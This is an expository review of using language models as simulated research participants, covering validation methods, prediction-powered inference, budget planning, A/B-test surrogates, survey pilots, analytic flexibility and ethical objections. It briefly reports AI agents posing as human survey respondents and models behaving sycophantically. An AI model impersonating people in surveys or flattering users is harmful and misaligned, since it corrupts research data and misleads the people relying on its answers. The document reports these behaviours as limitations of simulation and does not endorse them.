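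Online panels may also include programs posing as people. Westwood (2025) built a language-model agent that answers surveys, and the title of his paper calls such models a potential existential threat to online survey research. Suppose that 40% of people agree with a statement, a simulation estimates 60%, and a fifth of the panel consists of bots that answer as the simulation does. The panel's result will be 44%, so the simulation's error will appear to be 16 points instead of 20.

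Researchers can reduce these problems by using large, preregistered studies that have been replicated, and by recruiting people through channels that are harder for bots to enter. But large, replicated studies are often famous, and famous studies are the most likely to be in a model's training text.

### Sampling from a defined family of cases

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) offer the most rigorous way to extend trust from tested cases to untested ones. They list every case they want to make claims about, then test the model on a random sample of them, so nobody has to judge whether the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

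Manning and Horton began with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. They wrote prompts describing players who think different numbers of steps ahead, and had GPT-4o play with each prompt. They then found the mix of prompts that best reproduced the choices of fewer than 200 people in an earlier experiment, and tested that mix on other versions of the game. Prompts based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types could also match one version, but they did not match others.

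Next they varied six features of the game, such as the range of numbers and the rule for winning the bonus, which produced 883,320 different games. They drew 1,500 at random and recruited people to play them. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. About three people per game was enough, because the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of games.

The table shows how much more probability the simulation gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did (as a geometric mean):

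| Alternative | Simulation's advantage |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no special instructions | 1.54 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a standard model of players who think different numbers of steps ahead | 1.48 times |
| Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing their choice | 1.38 times |
| The same probability for every number | 1.22 times |

Because Manning and Horton sampled the games at random, these comparisons hold, within a known margin of error, for the average of all 883,320 games, including more than 880,000 that nobody has played. They hold even if some of the games were in GPT-4o's training data, since those games were as likely to be selected as the rest.

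The simulation's accuracy was modest, however. The last row of the table implies that the other three methods did worse than giving every number the same probability, so beating them was less of an achievement than it seems. The number that the simulation considered most likely was the one people chose 24% of the time, in games with about a dozen options on average. (Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, and Horton advises Anthropic, but they preregistered all the comparisons except the one with the cognitive hierarchy.)

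This method partly avoids the circularity, since data from some games supports a claim about games without any data. But the claim is about an average, so a researcher can't tell from it whether the simulation works for a particular game. In about 28% of the sampled games, GPT-4o without instructions predicted people's choices at least as well as this method did, although some of those cases are due to chance because each game had so few players.

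The claim also applies only within the family. Manning and Horton acknowledge that no statistical procedure can guarantee good predictions in arbitrary new settings without a correct model of what causes the behavior. Researchers can list every version of a number game and draw from the list at random, but they can't do this for questions about trust or prejudice.

### Studies newer than the model

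Testing a model on studies newer than its training data avoids leakage. Ludwig and colleagues recommend open models with fixed, published weights, because nothing published after the weights could have been in the training data. With a closed model, researchers have to rely on the company's stated cutoff date, and the company may keep changing the model.

Few researchers have run such tests. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 53 studies that compared language models with people. Only one of those studies tested predictions on new scenarios, and it was the project in which GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 survey experiments.

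Even if a model does well on new studies, its errors may still be related to the treatment in the next study, which may be quite unlike the ones in the test. Researchers could combine this test with Manning and Horton's idea by having a model predict the results of every experiment that a group of laboratories plans to run in the next year. This would give them an error rate for a defined set of real studies, although it would apply only to that model and to studies of that kind.

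### Cautious extension and laboratory mice

Austin Kozlowski and James Evans, two of the researchers who simulated American attitudes to COVID-19, are more willing to use models beyond the tested cases. According to Hullman and colleagues, their *Simulating Subjects* (2025) suggests that if a model's answers match people's in one context, that may be enough to justify using it where human answers are difficult or impossible to get, as with attitudes in the past.

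If the alternative is no evidence, a simulation that did well on the nearest available test may be better than a guess. Scientists routinely extend their findings to untested cases, as when doctors give a drug to patients who weren't in the trial. But doctors are extending a result from some people to others, whose bodies work in much the same way. A researcher who simulates the past relies on a model that works differently from people to keep giving human-like answers in a new setting.

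Kozlowski and Evans note that slightly rewording a prompt can disrupt a model's responses, and they expect models to be better at simulating reactions to written messages than the effects of tone or gesture. Extending a simulation to an untested case is therefore most reasonable when the new case is also written and differs from the tested ones in only a few known ways. Even then, the researcher is accepting a risk of unknown size, and readers of the results need to know that.

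One could also defend simulation by comparing language models to laboratory animals. Biologists learn a great deal from mice, although a mouse is a poor imitation of a person. Biologists have an independent reason to expect some results to carry over, because mice and people inherited many of the same organs and biochemical processes from common ancestors. Language models learn from text people write, which is a reason to expect them to make similar statements but a weaker reason to expect them to make similar choices.

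Drug developers also test promising drugs on people before selling them, so the comparison supports using simulations to choose what to study, not to replace the study. Researchers have compared mice with people for decades and have learned something about when results in mice don't hold for people. They could learn similar things about language models, but AI developers replace the models so often that much of that knowledge would soon be out of date.

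### Can anyone predict the failures?

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that the errors of language models "cannot be reliably predicted". Researchers do have some warning signs, though. They can check for one without human data by changing the model or the wording of the prompt and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial news headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral for a company, using nine prompts for each model, and then related the labels to the company's later stock returns. The estimated relationship changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the model and prompt, so at least some of the estimates must be wrong. Agreement between models is less informative than disagreement, because models can share an error. In Pew's test, for example, both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 underestimated the share of Americans who want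 abortion to be legal in all cases.

A small simulated effect is another warning sign, because even a slight bias can reverse it. Hullman and colleagues describe an earlier project by Manning, Zhu and Horton in which simulations correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Past failures are also a reason for caution with sensitive topics, recent events and groups that appear rarely in the training text.

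With a random sample of cases, researchers can also see which types of case a simulation predicts badly. Manning and Horton's games had 11 bonus rules, and their simulation clearly beat equal probabilities under only seven of them. Someone choosing a new game from the same family would therefore know in advance that the simulation was less likely to be useful under the other four rules, but not whether it would fail in that particular game.

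Outside such a family, predicting a failure takes the same kind of argument as heuristic validation: the model failed in A, and B resembles A. The argument is no more certain when it predicts failure than when it predicts success, but a mistake usually does less harm, because the researcher only runs a human study that wasn't strictly necessary. Wrongly trusting a simulation can lead a researcher to publish a false claim about people.

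## Can a small human sample correct a large simulated one?

A small human sample can correct a large simulated one if the researcher chooses the people at random from the population that the simulation represents. The researcher can then use their answers to remove the model's bias. But in tests on real data, adding the simulated answers has improved precision at most as much as recruiting about 15% more human participants would.

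### Correcting a simulated average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the basic method, which works with any program that makes predictions. It builds on an estimator that survey statisticians already used. Suppose a town has a register of its 10,000 adults and wants to know how many support a new tram line (all figures invented):

1. The researcher simulates all 10,000 residents, and 62% of the simulated answers are "yes".
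2. The researcher picks 200 residents at random and asks them. Of these people, 50% say yes.
3. Among the simulated answers for the same 200 residents, 58% are "yes", so the model overstates their support by 8 points.
4. The researcher subtracts this gap from the result for the whole town: 62% − 8 points = 54%.

If *f* is a resident's simulated answer and *Y* their real one, the formula for an average is:

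corrected average = (1/*N*) Σ *f* − (1/*n*) Σ (*f* − *Y*)

The first sum covers all *N* simulated residents, and the second covers only the *n* residents who answered in person. In a random sample, the average gap between *f* and *Y* is the same, apart from chance, as the gap in the whole town. Subtracting it therefore gives an unbiased estimate however poor the model is. If the model had answered "yes" for everybody, the gap would have been 50 points, and the corrected result would have been 100% − 50 points = 50%, the same as the 200 people's own answers. Unbiased means right on average over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, so a single estimate can still be wrong.

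The guarantee fails if the 200 people are volunteers who differ from their neighbors in ways the model doesn't capture, because the gap measured on them is wrong for the rest of the town. Hullman and colleagues point to a newer method for such samples, but it needs an accurate model of either who takes part or how people answer. The researcher also can't use the 200 people's answers to improve the prompt first, because the model would then fit those people better than everyone else and the gap would look too small.

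In an experiment, the researcher can make the correction separately for each group. In the invented donation experiment described earlier, a random sample of people in each group would show that the simulation was two points too low without the message and two points too high with it. Correcting both errors would lower the estimated effect from 14 points to about 10, with some sampling error.

### What decides the gain

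The corrected result for the tram line can also be written as 50% + (62% − 58%). The simulation suggests that the 200 people happen to be four points less keen on the tram than the town as a whole, so the researcher raises the human result by four points. The model's overall bias cancels out because it affects both simulated figures, so the model only has to distinguish likely supporters from likely opponents.

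If it can't, the adjustment adds noise. Suppose the model answers for each resident by tossing a coin. The two simulated figures then differ only by chance, and adding that difference to the human result makes it less precise than before. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the people questioned)

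A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate for the tram line would be 52%. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so the researcher can use the data to pick the weight that gives the most precise result. For an average, with a very large simulated sample, the best weight is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the real answers and divided by that of the simulated ones.

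The effective sample size is the number of people who would give the same precision without any simulation. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, it is:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *r*²)

The table shows what 200 people are worth when human and simulated answers vary equally:

| Correlation (*r*) | Original method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
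| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.85 | 667 | 721 |

Without the weight, the simulation makes the estimate less precise at any correlation below 0.5 when the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones. Flattening lowers that threshold, because a model that gives similar answers for everybody adds less noise. If the simulated answers vary only half as much, the threshold is 0.25.

The correlation in this formula is across individuals. The 0.85 reported for GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments is a correlation across experiments, so it can't be put into the formula to conclude that 200 people would count as 721. A model could predict perfectly which messages work but predict no better than chance which participants will agree with them, and then the correction wouldn't increase the effective sample size.

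### Dividing a budget between people and simulations

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, use prediction-powered inference to plan studies. They treat human participants as the gold standard and simulated answers as "potentially informative observations". A researcher who knows roughly how well the model predicts people, and what each kind of answer costs, can calculate the best mix of human and simulated answers.

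With *n* people and *N* simulated participants, including simulated versions of those people, the effective sample size for an average is:

1 / [(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/*N*]

More simulated participants shrink only the second term, so the first soon limits the precision. Suppose a human answer costs $5, a simulated one costs 1 cent, and the researcher has $1,000, which would pay for 200 people. The best mixes are approximately:

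| Correlation | People | Simulated participants | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 198 | 1,000 | 205 |
| 0.5 | 195 | 2,500 | 253 |
| 0.85 | 187 | 6,500 | 627 |

Even with the best model, the researcher should spend more than 93% of the money on human participants. The simulation lets the researcher learn more from their answers, but it replaces very few participants.

In a mixed-subjects design, the prediction-powered formula estimates the average over people alone, because its two simulated averages have the same expected value and cancel. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) argues instead that the design estimates an average over a combined population of people and simulations, which would be true if researchers simply pooled the two sets of answers.

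Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed, starts with the model's answers for everyone and corrects them with human answers from a sample whose selection probabilities the researcher has set. The probabilities can differ, so a researcher who expects the model to do badly for rural residents can sample them at twice the usual rate, then give half the weight to each difference between their answers and the model's. With equal probabilities, the simplest version for an average is identical to prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1, so it can also do worse than using the human answers alone.

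The same calculations apply to a model judge, a language model that grades another AI system's answers. Developers often check the judge against a few human ratings, then discard them and rely on the model. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) instead proposes a two-stage design in which the model rates every answer, human experts rate a random subset, and the final estimate uses both. If *r*² is 0.70, 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings give an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings alone. Reaching that precision takes at least 60 human ratings, however many model ratings are added.

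Experts can also concentrate on the answers that the model rates least accurately. In one of Kim's examples, *r*² is 0.8 for half of the answers and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan has experts rate 33 answers from the first half and 61 from the second. That total of 94 is only slightly lower than the 101 or so needed if they sample both halves at the same rate. The plan also depends on a pilot study to estimate *r*². If a researcher plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, 65 human ratings will give the precision of about 126 instead of 200. Kim also assumes that the experts are right, so the method can't help where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

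### What studies have gained so far

The gains on real data have been small. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. That is roughly what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human responses to correct simulations of two large social surveys and gained up to 14%, equivalent to 14 more people. Jessica Hullman puts the largest gain in the existing demonstrations at about 15%.

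Better models may raise these figures, but people are only partly predictable, since many don't hold consistent views across political issues. The digital twins in the Twin-2K-500 project had a correlation of 0.20 with their human counterparts on new questions, which would make a sample of 200 people as informative as one of 208. Even the conventional statistical model trained on the same records had a correlation below 0.29, and a correlation of 0.29 would make the sample as informative as one of about 218.

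The correction works with any predictor, so a language model should be compared with cheaper ones. If age and party already predict an answer well, an ordinary regression on them may give most of the gain. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* reports something similar for a related method, in which every participant is human and the researcher uses a prediction of each person's outcome to reduce noise. On a technology platform, the language model's predictions added little beyond the data on users' behavior before the experiment. The gains were greater where much of the information about people was text.

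Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to estimate the model's bias would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. For a study with 100 participants, they probably would, because recruiting 14 more people is easier than building and checking a simulation. They may prefer to add a simulation when each participant is expensive or the sample is large. At the invented prices above, the 1,275 extra participants in Broska's study would have cost $6,375, and simulating 110,000 decisions $1,100.

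### Carrying a correction to a new study

All of these methods need human participants in the study they correct. Many companies hope to learn the model's errors from past experiments, then run new experiments on the model alone. This requires the further assumption that the errors will be the same in the new study.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a paper by researchers at Spotify, examines this assumption for A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to see one of two versions of something. The paper borrows the idea of a surrogate from medicine, where a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's eventual health. It uses the model's prediction as a surrogate for the user's behavior. The researcher learns from past tests how predictions relate to behavior, then uses that relationship to convert new predictions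 into estimates of what people would do.

The conversion gives the right effect under two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the prediction captures everything about the treatment that affects behavior. Suppose the model predicts the same number of clicks for two headlines, but people find one irritating and click on it less. The conversion gives both headlines the same value, so it misses the difference. The second, comparability, is that predictions relate to behavior in the same way in the new study as in the old ones.

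Persson and colleagues tried the method on headlines from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of A/B tests between 2013 and 2015. They used 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click-through rate (the share of viewers who click) ten times, and the researchers averaged the predictions. Averaging matters because random variation in the predictions pulls the converted effect towards zero. If that variation is as large as the real differences between predictions, a straight-line conversion recovers half of the effect from one prediction per headline and 91% from the average of ten.

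The researchers compared three ways of converting predictions into click-through rates. One fitted a straight line, and the other two, random forests and boosted trees, combined many decision trees and so could fit a curve. They always fitted each method on different tests from the ones they applied it to.

| | Effect of a question headline, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
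| People | −0.116 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

Persson and colleagues conclude that the two tree methods close the gap, because chance could explain the remaining difference from the human effect. This reading is generous, since both methods still missed about a third of the effect, and their estimates are less precise than the straight line's, which makes a real error harder to detect.

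Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* also reports a falsification test, which can show that a conversion is wrong but can't prove that it is right. The researchers fitted each conversion to the earliest 80% of the tests and checked whether it gave the correct average click-through rate in the rest. The straight line was off by 0.20 percentage points (3.8 standard errors) and failed. The tree methods were within 1.6 standard errors and passed. The paper attributes the failure to the straight line being too rigid. Click-through rates also changed over the years, and a straight line that includes the date extends any earlier trend into the later period, which may explain some of the error.

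The falsification test checks the average level of clicks, not the effect of the headline. A conversion that is too high by the same amount for both headlines could fail the test and still give the right effect. Here the straight line did badly on both the level and the effect, and its effect was 2.3 standard errors from the human one.

Headlines are close to an ideal case for this method because they are short, similar texts with thousands of earlier tests available. A new price or page layout may have no such history, in which case researchers can't check either assumption without human participants. Suppose a charity applies the corrections from the donation experiment to a second message. The simulated averages are 48 and 57, so the charity corrects them to 50 and 55 and reports an effect of 5. If the simulated average for the second message is actually five points too low, the true average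 is 62 and the true effect is 12. The simulated data wouldn't reveal the mistake, and the margin of error carried over from the first study wouldn't account for it.

Persson and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error that a change in the mix of cases could cause. For early versus late Upworthy tests, the limit was 3.3, which is uninformative because an effect on a click-through rate can't exceed 1. The actual error was tiny, but they could only know that because they also had human click data for the later tests.

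A correction also applies to only one model, prompt and temperature setting. Spotify warns that a relationship learned today may not hold in six months. Each new model would need new human data, although researchers could reuse old experiments if the new model hadn't been trained on the results.

Persson and colleagues therefore suggest running a small human pilot of each new treatment and choosing its size by weighing its cost against the expected cost of a wrong decision. A company about to change prices for millions of customers would need a larger pilot than one choosing a headline for a day. The pilot collects human answers from the new study, so the company can correct the simulation without assuming that the model makes the same errors as in earlier studies.

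## What can simulations do in a study that still ends with people?

Simulations can help researchers find ideas, repair questions and choose designs, provided that human answers decide the result. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They list five problems that stand in the way of wider use:

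- Diversity: simulated answers vary less than human ones.
- Bias: simulations are systematically wrong about certain groups. Making a model fairer can make this worse. About 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives are men, so a simulation in which half are women is less accurate.
- Sycophancy: models give answers that please the user, and may be more trusting or agreeable than people.
- Alienness: models can reach human-like answers by processes unlike human ones, which may show up in the details.
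- Generalization: a simulation may fail in situations unlike those researchers have already studied.

Anthis and colleagues believe researchers can solve all five problems. They expect that as simulations improve, researchers will use them to recheck published findings and eventually to run complete studies, such as tests of policies too large to try on people.

### Generating hypotheses

A researcher with dozens of ideas can simulate them all, then test the promising ones with people. If a simulation makes a bad idea look promising, the researcher wastes one human study, which will probably expose the mistake. Missing a good idea can be worse, because nobody tests it with people.

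Models may miss the most valuable ideas. Anthis and colleagues note that in the project on 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople. But the project didn't report how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people found hard to predict, and scientists would learn most from those. Until someone measures this, it is safer to use simulations to add ideas to a list than to remove ideas from it.

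### Finding ambiguous questions

Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, built a tool that looks for flaws in draft studies. It has 50 simulated participants take a survey and saves the reasoning the model writes before each answer. A second model then looks for signs that participants understood a question differently.

One draft question asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content in the past 30 days. A simulated participant who knew little about AI doubted they could recognize such content and answered "Not sure". Another, who knew a lot, expected to spot it and answered "Often". The question therefore mixed how much AI content people had seen with how well they could recognize it. The tool suggested asking about content that people believed was AI-generated.

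The simulated answers don't have to be accurate for this to work. If a question has two plausible readings, it needs rewording even if the model is wrong about which people would read it each way. One researcher who tried the tool complained that its simulated Indians came from "a very 1980s archetype", but still found its criticisms useful.

Hazra and colleagues compared three ways of finding problems in the survey on AI content. They paid six people to take it and criticize each question, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to criticize it without simulating anyone, and ran their tool. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (serious enough to compromise the results).

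| | Criticisms of existing questions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 103 | 1.53 |
| Claude alone | 34 | 2.31 |
| The tool | 82 | 2.44 |

The difference in ratings between the tool and Claude alone could easily be due to chance. But the tool found 49 important problems that Claude alone missed, while Claude alone found only 11 that the tool missed. Some of this advantage may come from the tool's newer version of Claude and its list of known design errors rather than from the simulated participants. The raters were the tool's own developers. The human pilot was also weak, since only two of the six people offered any criticism.

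Some evidence from people suggests that the problems are real. Twelve other researchers tried the tool on their own studies, including one who surveys women in Ethiopia about digital finance. The tool flagged that her survey asked women without a phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. Her team had already found and fixed similar problems during fieldwork. Another researcher recognized themes from his own interviews in the tool's output. However, Hazra and colleagues don't report how many problems from earlier pilots the tool missed, or any test in which people answered both the original and the revised surveys, so we don't know whether the revisions improve the data.

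A false alarm takes up the researcher's time and can make a survey longer. The 12 researchers lowered the tool's severity ratings for problems 199 times and raised them 51 times. Of the 11 who compared using the tool with reviewing a study alone, five said the tool took longer and four said it was quicker.

A missed ambiguity is harder to catch later, because two people may choose the same answer for different reasons and the final data won't show it. Researchers can find such problems by asking a few people to explain how they understood each question, so a simulation shouldn't replace that step.

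### Choosing among designs

Researchers often search through many designs, few of which have any effect on people, and small human pilots produce many false positives. Hullman and colleagues describe simulating every design instead, then testing only the promising ones on people. This could also find larger effects than a few human pilots would.

How much screening by simulation saves depends on how well the simulation separates good designs from bad ones. Suppose 10 of 100 designs work. The weak screen below keeps 80% of the designs that work and 75% of those that don't, which is close to what Cui and colleagues found when they simulated 156 experiments. The figures for the better screen are invented.

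| | Working designs kept | Useless designs kept | Share of kept designs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Weak screen | 8 | 68 | 11% |
| Better screen | 8 | 18 | 31% |

Both screens lose two good designs, but the weak one gains almost nothing in return, while the better one cuts the number of human tests from 100 to 26.

The human tests can't reveal the lost designs, because people never see them. A researcher could check for them by testing a few randomly chosen rejects on people. But a sample of ten from the better screen's 74 rejects would have only about a one in four chance of including a design that works, so this check is more useful to a company or laboratory that can combine results from many projects.

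### Rehearsing the analysis and planning the sample

Researchers can use simulated answers to test a survey and its analysis before the real answers arrive. The test can reveal that the survey software sends people to the wrong question or records a scale backwards. It also lets researchers decide how to analyze the data before seeing any real results.

The researcher can also use random numbers for much of this, building in an effect of known size and checking that the analysis detects it. Simulated participants don't get bored or quit halfway, so their answers are also tidier than real ones. If the analysis fails on real data, the researcher will notice, but will have to change the plan after seeing the results.

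Anthis and colleagues also recommend simulated pilots for estimating effect sizes. This is riskier, because simulations usually exaggerate effects, which leads researchers to recruit too few people. Researchers won't notice the mistake from the human study, because finding no effect will look like evidence against the hypothesis. It is safer to choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

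### When a party can use simulated voters

Political parties test ideas on focus groups, in which six to ten people discuss a topic. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when simulated focus groups are acceptable.

The rules depend first on what the party wants to learn. If it wants to know how voters form their views by talking to one another, it needs real groups, even when the stakes are low, because simulated voters agree too readily, drift out of character and leave out minority views. Novelli adds, in an interview with Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that models imitate average behavior well but not outliers, who can change other people's minds.

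If the party only wants to compare messages, a simulation may help. The rules then depend on what a mistake would cost:

| Use | What the party needs |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Simulated voters, even ones based only on a prompt |
| Reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Simulated voters based on real data, preferably with a quick check on people |
| Paid advertising or targeting | Real groups or experiments, with simulations used only to suggest what to test |

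Novelli and colleagues would ban some uses outright, including simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, and tailoring messages to keep people from voting.

They illustrate the rules with an invented campaign. A party tries three messages on simulated swing voters, who find message A the most engaging and show little interest in C. In live groups, people raise doubts about A that did not come up in the simulation, and respond most strongly to B, so the party chooses B. The live groups correct the simulation's ranking of A and B but don't evaluate C, so the party would not learn if C was the best message.

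Novelli and colleagues also worry that campaign staff who rely on simulations will get worse at interpreting real conversations. They describe another danger, "results shopping", in which rival factions keep commissioning simulations until one gives the answer they want. Researchers can unintentionally do much the same thing.

### One question, 252 simulations

Simulating participants requires choosing a model, a prompt and settings, and there is rarely one right choice. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much these choices matter, using data from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One asked whether people generally get what they deserve, and the other asked about gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. The correlation between scores on the two was 0.26.

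Cummins then simulated the same people in 252 ways, using different combinations of nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning, three amounts of demographic information, and three ways of presenting the questions (all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one by one). A researcher could defend almost any of these combinations in a paper.

Among the 232 combinations that gave a usable result, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With 85 participants, anything beyond about 0.21 in either direction is statistically significant, so a researcher could have reported a strong relationship, no relationship or the opposite one. Changing only the temperature could be enough, as these results for GPT-3.5 show:

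| Temperature | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |
| People | 0.26 |

A sample of 85 is small, so the human correlation is uncertain. But random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain the wide range, because the results were just as spread out at a temperature of zero, where the answers hardly vary between runs.

Cummins also repeated Argyle and colleagues' third study in 66 ways. That study compared the strength of the relationships among people's answers with the strength of those among simulated answers. The correlation between the two patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. Another 13 ways of running the study gave too few usable answers, partly because models refused to predict people's race, gender or age.

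Researchers can't rely on settings that worked in another study. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, with full information about each person, matched people best in the repeat of Argyle's study but did worse than most other combinations on the two questionnaires. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones.

### What to fix, report and keep apart

If a researcher tries ten settings and each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one false positive is about 40%. The best protection is to choose the exact model version, prompt and settings before seeing any results. Cummins recommends that researchers also state in advance what the simulation is for, which human data they will compare it with, and what counts as a good match. Anthis and colleagues suggest preregistering the simulation's predictions alongside those of human experts.

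Researchers who need to try several settings can tune the simulation on half of their human data and test it on the other half. When Cummins did this with the two questionnaires, the best combination of settings gave a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, close to the human value of 0.165. In the second half, the same combination gave −0.02, while the human value was 0.357. Each half had only about 42 people, so the first match was probably luck. In the repeat of Argyle's study, with 250 people in each half, the match fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

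Researchers should also report every combination they tried, including those that produced refusals or nonsense. Cummins suggests a specification curve, a chart that orders all the results from lowest to highest and shows which settings produced each one. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on a few convenient choices. This takes time, and Cummins asks whether that time might be better spent collecting human data.

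Simulated answers need clear labels because they look just like human answers in a spreadsheet. Suppose a researcher combines 100 people, on whom a message has no effect, with 900 simulated participants, on whom the effect is 0.2. The combined effect is 0.18, and all of it comes from the simulated participants. The final test should therefore include only people, unless the researcher uses a formal statistical correction. It should also exclude anyone whose answers helped the researcher choose the design, since chance features of those answers may have influenced the choice.

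If the researcher follows these rules, trying a hundred designs on a model doesn't make a false positive more likely in any one human test, because the simulations contain no information about how chance will affect the new participants' answers. Trying many designs on people does make at least one false positive more likely, so the researcher must also report the human tests that failed.

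## What is lost when people are left out?

Even if a simulation predicted every answer correctly, the people it replaced would lose the chance to object to the question and some influence over what others do with the answers. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the study. Customers lose little when a soft-drink company simulates them to choose a flavor, but a city that simulates its residents instead of consulting them denies them a chance to influence its decisions.

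### Asking people and predicting them

A poll asks people what they think, whereas a simulation predicts what they would say. Even if a model correctly predicts that 54% of a town will vote to build a library, the town still has to hold the vote, because the decision belongs to the residents. Polls also give people some influence, although they don't decide anything. James Bisbee, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, points out in Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) that politicians rely on polls to understand the public mood and adjust their policies. He also thinks it is wrong in principle to study people by simulating them.

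People can also refuse a question or correct it. Suppose a survey asks nurses whether low pay or long hours would make them quit. A nurse may reply that neither would, but that her fear of the car park at night might. A model could suggest that reason too, but the researcher would then have to ask nurses whether it was true. Hoda Heidari, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Can generative AI replace humans in qualitative research studies*, says that participants contribute nuances that models can't, "no matter how good the technology is". Her team couldn't test future models, but an interviewee can always mention something no record contains, such as what happened to her last week.

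People also change their minds. Pew Research Center notes that Democrats and Republicans switched places in their views of Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. A model can learn about such a change only if someone surveys people or observes what they do. If every pollster had already moved to simulation, there might have been no new survey data showing it.

### Representation, inclusion and understanding

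Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI. Thirteen were papers or technical reports, including those by Argyle, Aher, Dillion and Horton, and three were commercial products. Ten were in favor of replacement, five were mixed and one was critical. The proposals gave four main reasons:

| Reason for replacing people | Proposals that gave it |
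|---|---|
| Speed and scale | 14 |
| Lower cost | 8 |
| More diverse data | 8 |
| Protecting participants from harm | 6 |

Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may solve many practical problems, such as false statements, outdated attitudes and missing minority views. They argue that replacing human participants with models would still conflict with three values.

One loss is representation, which means acting in people's interests and responding when their views change. Another is inclusion, which means giving people some power over the work. Participants can withhold their data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a journalist. If a company simulates a marginalized group to make its data more diverse, the group's members are still excluded and also lose these powers.

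This argument is strongest when participants had power over the research. Someone who clicks through an online survey for two dollars can quit, but has no say in what the researchers study. Replacing her with a language model takes away much less than replacing a panel of disabled people who help design a wheelchair.

The third value is understanding. Researchers interpret an answer partly by imagining themselves in the participant's place. Agnew and colleagues illustrate this with an alien that wanders into a laboratory and nudges a computer mouse, recording a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher can't tell whether the alien prefers anything. Language models are less foreign to us than the alien because they learn from human text, but Agnew and colleagues think researchers can imagine themselves in a model's place only to a very limited extent. A psychologist who wants to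 explain people's choices needs this kind of understanding, though a company that only wants to forecast sales may not.

Agnew and colleagues suggest letting participants help set a project's agenda and check whether the simulations represent them. This would answer part of their objection, but it would also use some of the time and money the simulation was meant to save.

### Studying models instead of minds

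Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) make a related case in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, a reply to Dillion and colleagues. They call human subjects "in various ways indispensable" and argue against the suggestion that models might replace the people and minds that moral psychologists study. Dillion and colleagues say such replacement would require humanlike responses.

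Humanlike responses may not be enough to explain how people reach moral judgments. Suppose people rate a lie as wrong because they imagine being deceived, while a model produces the same rating because its training text contains similar judgments. Studying the model wouldn't reveal the role of imagination in human morality.

Supporters hope that simulations will let psychologists study more populations and settings, but Molly Crockett and Lisa Messeri warn in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* that simulations could instead entrench practices that narrow the field. Simulations could also encourage what Crockett and Messeri call "illusions of generalizability", in which researchers believe that their findings apply more widely than they do.

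A psychologist could simulate people from 60 countries doing a written task. The results would look like evidence about most of the world, but they would all come from one model and one kind of task. If such studies became the norm, researchers might neglect questions that require measuring reaction times or watching people talk, which would narrow the field even if every simulated answer were right.

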